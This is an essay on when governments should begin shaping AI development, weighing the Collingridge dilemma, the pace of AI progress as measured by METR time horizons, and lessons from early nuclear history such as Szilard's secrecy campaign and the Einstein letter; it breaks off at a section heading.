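# Government involvement in AI development and the comparison with nuclear technology

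## The argument for acting early, and the background to the nuclear comparison

Governments help develop new technologies by funding research, buying the results, keeping some of them secret and writing rules about who may do what. People disagree about when this involvement should start for artificial intelligence. Many researchers, officials and company heads think governments should begin to shape AI while companies are still developing it, before all its effects are clear. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy, like electricity. It is also dual-use, because the same systems serve both beneficial civilian purposes and harmful or military ones.

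Nuclear technology is the precedent that comes up most often. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Several focus on the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to control or prevent it. Scholars dispute whether the two technologies are similar enough for the comparison to guide policy, but they can't make progress on that question until the argument the comparison is meant to support is clear.

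### The premises

The argument for early involvement depends on three claims about the world:

1. Early choices about a technology become hard to reverse.
2. Public institutions take years to build.
3. AI changes faster than institutions do.

If all of these claims hold, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will start building its institutions too late to affect the choices that mattered. Each claim could be false. The claim about reversal would be false if societies had often redirected mature technologies without unacceptable losses. The claim about institutions would be false if governments had regularly produced competent agencies within months of needing them. The claim about speed can partly be settled by measurement, but the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

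So far, the evidence on whether choices about AI can be reversed mostly shows that AI is being adopted. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes how a technology can become locked in through physical infrastructure, debts and other financial obligations, organisations' routines, the labour market, and dependence on particular suppliers. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This does not show that the choices are irreversible. An operator can replace software more easily than a power station, at least while the staff still remember how to work without it. Other steps are irreversible from the start. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers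 that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty for this argument in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Writers on technology policy now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

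Croy (1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge was writing, these effects were obvious, but changing course had become very hard because so many other things had come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, in which changing one established technology comes to require changing many others.

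More study at the start would not necessarily remove the ignorance, because some of the knowledge a regulator wants does not exist yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them at scale and work them into social and economic life.

Both sides can use the dilemma. Advocates of early action argue from it that delay makes change expensive, while their opponents argue that early rule-makers do not know what they are doing. Several objections follow from the opponents' argument.

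One risk of acting early is that the rules will be bad. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, notes that early attempts to regulate activity on computer networks sometimes went too far. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for relying on risk categories that presume lawmakers can define and contain risk in advance.

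Bad rules can be hard to repeal because rules, like technologies, become entrenched. Companies organise their products and legal departments around a rule, officials build careers on it, and those who have already paid to comply have a reason to defend it against newcomers who have not. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can lock systems into paths that are hard to correct through later regulation. Advocates of early action who accept that technology becomes hard to reverse cannot easily deny that the same is true of law.

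Another danger is regulatory capture, in which the industry ends up steering its regulator. The risk seems greatest early on, when most of the people who understand a technology work for the companies that make it. Officials then depend on those companies for information, advice and often recruits. Large firms can also afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business, so they may welcome a strict rule for reasons that have little to do with safety.

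The usual reply is that early measures need not settle how the technology should develop. A government can start by requiring companies to report what they are building, how they tested it and what went wrong, and by hiring people who can assess those reports. It can also put an expiry date on its rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends a similar approach, in which lawmakers treat policies as provisional and include procedures for revision and rollback from the outset.

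Collingridge's own answer was similar. Collingridge believed that nobody could predict the consequences of a new technology, and so advised decision-makers to prefer "corrigible" choices, meaning ones that are easy to correct. In Croy's account, a choice is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does only a little damage, and they can undo that damage soon and at small expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that the many authors who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment as it develops, and preferring many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The last remedy is hard to reconcile with frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, which a handful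 of companies train in very large data centres.

Croy finds a weakness in Collingridge's advice to take the most corrigible path. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, because someone has to monitor for errors, bear them when they occur and put them right. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it or decide how much monitoring was worth paying for. The advice therefore gives little guidance in the period when Collingridge thought it most useful. Croy adds that a less flexible course can be more reasonable when a problem is pressing or time is short. Croy's own solution is to drop the assumption of total ignorance. People can predict some things about most technologies to some degree, and while they know little they should keep at least some corrigible options among the ones they pursue.

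Reporting requirements seem a fairly good answer to the objection from ignorance in the case of AI, because its developers and critics have some idea of what to look for. They are a weaker answer to the objection from capture, since the information still comes from the companies unless the government can test the systems itself. They also help little if nobody can undo the first serious mistake. Collingridge's definition requires that mistakes do little damage. A government that fears a very damaging one, such as the spread of a weapon or of a model that helps people make weapons, cannot rely on learning from error and will have to act on a prediction that may be wrong.

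### How fast AI moves, and how fast governments do

Legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change the "pacing problem", as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains. The size of the problem for AI depends on the measure. The most widely used measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, pays skilled people to do them, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon is not how long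 the model can run unattended, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continues and a legislature needs one year to pass a law, the horizon will double 12/3.6 ≈ 3.3 times in that year, growing roughly tenfold ($2^{3.3} \approx 10$). Lawmakers who began when models could do a 27-hour task would finish when models could do a 270-hour one, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for a person.

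For comparison, steps to control nuclear technology can be timed from 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped the first atomic bomb used in war on Hiroshima. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the technology under a civilian commission, just under a year later, on 1 August 1946. The IAEA was established in July 1957, about 12 years after Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, entered into force in March 1970, after almost 25 years.

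At METR's rate, the horizon would double 40 times in 12 years, growing by a factor of about a trillion, and the 27-hour task would become one of about three billion years. That figure is not credible, which shows that the extrapolation is usable for a year or two at most. The comparison with the IAEA cannot depend on it, and does not need to. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would still grow about 4,000-fold in the time that the IAEA took to set up. At that rate, a law that took a year to pass would face models with only twice the horizon, which a competent drafter could allow for. The case that AI will advance faster than new international institutions can be created is therefore much less sensitive to the exact rate than the case that it will advance faster than an ordinary statute can be passed.

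The 1946 Act shows that a legislature can create a powerful agency within a year when it feels enough urgency, so the premise that institutions take years fits international bodies better than domestic ones. The 12 years before the IAEA's founding included a failed attempt at international control in the 1940s and the start of the Cold War, and Eisenhower did not propose the agency until December 1953, so diplomats spent only part of that time designing it. Röhrlich also rejects as too simple the story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures at the time doubted that anyone could stop it. Much of the delay came from disagreement between states, which starting earlier would not by itself have removed.

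Nuclear weapons also changed quickly. The Hiroshima bomb had an explosive force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In March 1954, less than nine years later, the United States tested a bomb with a force of about 15 million tons, a thousand times as much. The IAEA was founded three years later.

The significance of the tenfold figure for AI is debatable, but the arithmetic holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would turn the factor of ten into between 8 and 13. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

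It is harder to say what a tenfold increase means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR says that models do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would leave the doubling time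 unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the worked example overstates how much real work will have changed by the time a law passes.

A more basic objection is that the length of task AI can complete is the wrong measure of how soon to act. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities does. Kapoor and Narayanan developed an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet and was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly,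 and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

Medicine is the essay's main example. Some people expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to cure most diseases rapidly. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think people should go on to ask whether institutions could make trials faster without making them less safe, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

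They think societies need many defences against the risks of AI, and that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, is only one. They call resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. This is partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a policy that depends on keeping such models in few hands would not be enough. They accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

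If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the premise about speed is weaker than it appears from METR's numbers, because a government has as long as it takes hospitals, firms and armies to reorganise. There is still a case for starting early, because reforming institutions and making infrastructure resilient are slow, and a government that wants the results in ten years has to begin well before then. But early action would put less weight on restricting the technology and more on preparing for it.

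The bottlenecks also slow some uses of AI more than others. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, while a criminal with a model that finds software flaws can use it without any such delay. If Pendleton and colleagues are right about critical infrastructure, adoption is already outpacing the safeguards in at least one important field.

### Fission, fissile material and the chronology

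Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, one of the uncharged particles found in nuclei. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons and tens of millions of times more energy than an atom releases when it burns. If on average at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. A reactor holds the average at one to produce steady power. If the average rises above one, the number of fissions grows exponentially.

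Few materials can sustain such a reaction. The most important of these fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so separating the two takes large and costly industrial plants. Plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature, and producing it in quantity requires a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from the spent fuel. Knowledge of fission spread around the world within weeks of its discovery, but fissile material stayed scarce, and making it left traces that others could look for. Most later schemes for control relied on this scarcity. Hatz describes several proposals that would give advanced computer chips the same role for AI.

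The main dates run from the first idea of a chain reaction to the entry into force of the NPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, conceives of a nuclear chain reaction |
| 1936 | The British Admiralty takes over Szilard's patent on the idea and keeps it secret |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, split uranium; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain the result as fission |
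| March–April 1939 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris publishes evidence that fission releases further neutrons |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt, who receives it in October |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls advise the British government that a bomb is feasible |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reaches the same conclusion |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a larger American effort |
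| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| January 1946 | The United Nations creates an Atomic Energy Commission |
| March 1946 | The US government publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on international control |
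| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the United Nations |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| December 1946 | The UN commission endorses the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States tests its first hydrogen device |
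| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an international agency in the "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| August 1954 | A new Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private American companies |
| 29 July 1957 | The IAEA's statute enters into force |
| February 1960 | France tests its first atomic bomb |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
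| October 1964 | China tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |

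## Leo Szilard's attempt to keep the chain reaction secret, 1933–1940

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction more than five years before the discovery of fission, and soon began trying to control who could use the idea. His efforts were an early test of whether scientists can foresee a dangerous technology and hold it back by agreement among themselves.

### The idea and the patent

Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use this energy with the means available was "talking moonshine". Results from his own laboratory supported him. The year before, two physicists there had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for particles),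 but even at one million electronvolts, only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so the experiment used about six million times more energy than it released. Albert Einstein and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr voiced similar doubts over the next few years, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens recount in *Nuclear Fission* (1986).

Szilard, who had left Berlin when Hitler came to power, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He realized that a reaction could continue without a steady supply of projectiles if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. The number of reactions would then double at each step. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve about $2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

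Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons bound together. He also suggested that beryllium might release two neutrons after absorbing one, but that reaction takes in energy instead of releasing it. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent in effect claimed that one could build a chain reaction if a suitable reaction existed. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks nobody had a good reason in 1934 to believe the scheme would work.

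British law allowed inventors to assign military patents to the Crown and have them kept secret. Szilard used this provision for his chain reaction patent, which the Admiralty took over in 1936. Historians disagree about his purpose. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the work, and quotes Szilard's warning to the government about explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted military officials to examine the idea and fund research. The officials funded none, and the patent stayed unpublished until 1949.

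In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that scientists agree to share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma that Collingridge described 45 years later. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought, correctly, that his proposed reactions would not work, and they suspected that he wanted to profit from the patents.

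By the end of 1938 Szilard had almost given up on the chain reaction. He had ruled out indium, one of his candidate elements, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned about fission and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

### From fission to the Paris papers, January to April 1939

Bohr and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years, but Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each did so independently within about a week of the news.

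Nobody yet knew whether fission released neutrons, or how many. The number was the most sensitive result in the field because it determined what share of the neutrons had to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. If each fission releases $\nu$ neutrons on average, that share is at least $1/\nu$, and the rest can escape or be lost to other reactions. The minimum is half with two neutrons per fission and about 29% with 3.5.

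Szilard was now in New York, where Fermi worked at Columbia University. When Szilard asked him to keep fission research secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and the Paris team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

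In mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that fission releases neutrons, and estimated that each fission releases about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Over the next few days Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for withholding the papers. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication.

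The group then learned that Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported the release of neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi concluded there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not published the number of neutrons. He also thought American silence would pressure Joliot-Curie, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read theirs. The group left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

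While Pegram considered it, Szilard and his friends organised a more complete scheme. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Halban, a close friend. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Bohr doubted that the plan would work but was willing to go along with it.

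Joliot-Curie refused. Weart, who reconstructed the decision from letters and interviews, found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team feared that someone else would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that every laboratory would obey a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and they expected copies to reach Germany anyway. A press report had also led them to think that a group in Washington had already announced the same result. That group had detected only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction by themselves.

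The second French paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It put the number of neutrons at about 3.5, well above the true value of about 2.5, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. By then Pegram had decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group had released its own papers.

German scientists responded within days. On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, alerted the education ministry after a colleague lectured on using uranium as a source of energy. The ministry convened a meeting on 29 April, where attendees decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. Officials soon banned exports of uranium compounds. By that summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. In Britain, the same paper prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn his government.

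The timing is good evidence that the April paper triggered these steps, but withholding it might have delayed them only briefly. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found fission in Berlin, and other German physicists could try to count the neutrons. Weart notes, however, that the experiment needed unusual skill and equipment and that only the groups in Paris and New York were doing it. That suggests withholding the paper could have delayed the steps by months, though nobody can say how many.

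### How secrecy took hold in America in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war began in September 1939, but Americans mostly continued. A letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt had led to a small government uranium committee, but the committee left secrecy to the physicists, so Szilard went on persuading them one at a time not to publish. In February 1940 he withheld his own long paper on reactor design. He also suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, since they would be giving up a chance to build their reputations.

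His next dispute with Fermi was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when Pegram later made the same request.

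In Germany Walther Bothe measured a value more than twice as high, probably because of impurities in his graphite. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord notes, however, that Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, so withholding it may still have helped, but the Germans might have missed their error even if it had been published.

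Scientists withheld research on plutonium less completely. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissile element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step in the process without seeing its connection with fission.

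According to Ord, German scientists worked out the plutonium route in July, about two months after the Americans, although they lacked a neutron source strong enough to produce a detectable amount. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, through espionage. Secrecy therefore did very little to delay Germany on the basic idea, but it kept the idea from the Soviet Union for about three years.

The Berkeley letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and strengthened the case for a formal system. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to consider censorship. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his subcommittee before printing them. The reviewers approved harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to selected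 researchers. Breit promised that scientists whose papers were withheld would eventually receive public credit, with the original dates. Within a few weeks he controlled American publication on fission, without any law or government participation.

The war contributed more to Breit's success than his protection of authors' claims to their discoveries, which Szilard's 1939 plan had also included. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had the standing of the Academy, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. He did not need agreement from abroad, as Szilard had needed Joliot-Curie's, because scientists in the other leading countries had already stopped publishing.

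The arrangement lasted much longer than its creators expected. The journal withheld the details of plutonium's discovery until after the war, according to a review in Inference of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein told Grace that civilian officials took over the scientists' system and that the army had turned it into military secrecy by 1943. But when the names of well-known scientists disappeared from the journals, Soviet physicists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

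### Grace's study of Szilard

Advocates of preparing early for advanced AI have cited Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology and reduced its dangers. In 2015 Katja Grace checked that story in a 72-page case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. She used primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews, including the one with Wellerstein.

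The summary in MIRI's *New report* credits Szilard with correctly predicting that a chain reaction would work, that a weapon based on it would be thousands of times as powerful as ordinary explosives, and that it could matter in the war with Germany. His patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful, keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging others to do the same. Grace concludes that the campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events might have gone), but that this may have made little difference because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

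Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution because it led to lasting institutions. In 1939, Szilard wanted to prevent publication of the result that set off government programmes. He failed, but he helped to create a system that later protected the American programme.

### Bohr's defence of open science

Bohr's practical objection to secrecy in 1939 was that scientists could not hide truly important results from military experts. He also thought a bomb very unlikely because separating enough uranium-235 would take a country's entire effort.

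Bohr also objected to secrecy on principle. He had spent decades building physics into an international community, and saw it as a small model of how a peaceful world might work. In such a community, scientists report unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, and anyone can find mistakes. Secrecy would make scientists answer to competing states instead of to each other, and would remove much of this checking.

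The wartime programmes support Bohr's argument about error. British researchers made the same mistake about graphite as Bothe did, and corrected it because the Americans shared Fermi's result. The Americans overlooked for two years that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. A secret programme can avoid some of these errors by sharing results among trusted groups, as Szilard had proposed, but it will have fewer people to catch them. Szilard accepted that drawback because he thought a German bomb would be far worse. Bohr was willing to cooperate with the scheme in 1939 despite his principles, which suggests he did not treat openness as an absolute rule.

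### Withholding AI results

Szilard foresaw the technology years ahead, but a government could have done little with his forecast. In 1934 his patent looked like one speculation among many and contained serious errors. The discovery of fission gave much firmer grounds for action, and it still came six and a half years before the first bomb. AI developers today are closer to the position of physicists in 1939, because they can test working systems instead of guessing whether the basic mechanism exists.

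The evidence on voluntary secrecy is less encouraging. An agreement fails if even one group able to make the discovery refuses to join. If ten groups each independently had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply would be only about 35% ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). In practice, groups watch each other, so one refusal makes others more likely. Fermi and Pegram, for example, both gave up on secrecy after the Paris group published.

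OpenAI's secrecy about its o1 model is a partial parallel from recent AI research. OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons, and published few details of the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. By withholding its own method, OpenAI had kept a broadly similar one out of public view for about four months. A version of DeepSeek's paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

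The DeepSeek case shows how quickly another capable group can supply what one company withholds, though it differs from 1939 because DeepSeek had not refused a request to keep a dangerous result secret. OpenAI's release of o1 had also revealed that the approach worked. Ord argues that feasibility was among the most important atomic secrets, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on a project that might fail. An AI company that sells access to a new capability reveals that it is feasible, even if the company publishes nothing about how it works.

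Companies have stronger reasons to withhold results than academic physicists did, but those reasons depend more on a result's commercial value than on its danger. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Such a policy could delay a dangerous finding, but it could equally delay one that would help outsiders make models safer. It would also not delay a harmful result that had no commercial value.

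Withholding information seems most useful when it is a specific, dangerous detail that few groups could reproduce, and when someone will use the delay to prepare a defence. Wider restraint probably needs an authority that can bind groups that would otherwise refuse. Some AI researchers have reached a similar view about slowing research. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Szilard had first asked his fellow scientists for restraint, and in 1940 he found that the government would leave it to them.

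## How scientists' warnings reached the British and American governments, 1939–1942

While Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet about fission, he was also trying to interest the American government in it. Two refugee physicists in Britain approached the British government a few months later and had much more success.

### The Einstein letter and the Uranium Committee

Szilard helped Einstein write to President Roosevelt because a letter from Einstein was more likely to reach him. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He thought one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He urged the president "to speed up the experimental work" (Lawrence Bush, *October 11*, 2015).

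The economist Alexander Sachs, an unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, could not present Einstein's letter to him until 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. According to *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history by the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. A week later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). This board became the Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs. The government gave the physicists $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

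Ord counts the next three years as a period of minor commitment, in which the United States spent about $15 million. Over the three years of major commitment that began in September 1942, it spent about $1.8 billion, 120 times as much. The president took notice of Einstein's letter within ten weeks, but large-scale funding did not begin for another three years.

A small committee was a fairly reasonable response in October 1939, when nobody had shown that a bomb could be small enough to use. That May, the French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It came to 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected escaping neutrons back in. The committee failed more seriously in 1941, when Briggs had much better evidence and did not pass it on.

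### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

That evidence came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham University. Earlier discussions had mostly concerned natural uranium and slow neutrons. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* instead described what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235.

A bomb works only if the chain reaction grows faster than the uranium expands, because expansion lets neutrons escape and stops the reaction. Frisch and Peierls calculated that with slow neutrons, the number of neutrons would take at least $10^{-4}$ seconds to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The uranium would blow itself apart in about the same time, releasing little more energy than an ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would cause fission without slowing down first, and the same growth would take about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ seconds, 1/25,000 as long.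 At that rate, one neutron could become $10^{24}$ in under a quarter of a microsecond.

Frisch and Peierls then estimated the critical mass. Fissions produce neutrons throughout a sphere of uranium, but neutrons escape only through its surface, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. They calculated that production would balance loss at a radius of 2.1 centimetres, which corresponds to about 600 grams. They expected a 5-kilogram bomb to release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

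The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. They had assumed that fast neutrons hit uranium-235 nuclei much more readily than they do. This made their critical radius about four times too small, and mass grows with the cube of the radius. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". Their main conclusion still held because an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of uranium about as easily as one kilogram.

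Frisch and Peierls also wrote a version for readers who were not physicists. They said the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They had no evidence of a German project, but all the relevant data were public, so they thought a project was quite possible. Since no shelter would protect people on a large scale, they thought the best defence was the threat to reply with a similar bomb. They argued that Britain should start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, because it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have one. They said the critical size was their only uncertain figure, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it.

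### The MAUD Committee and Oliphant's journey

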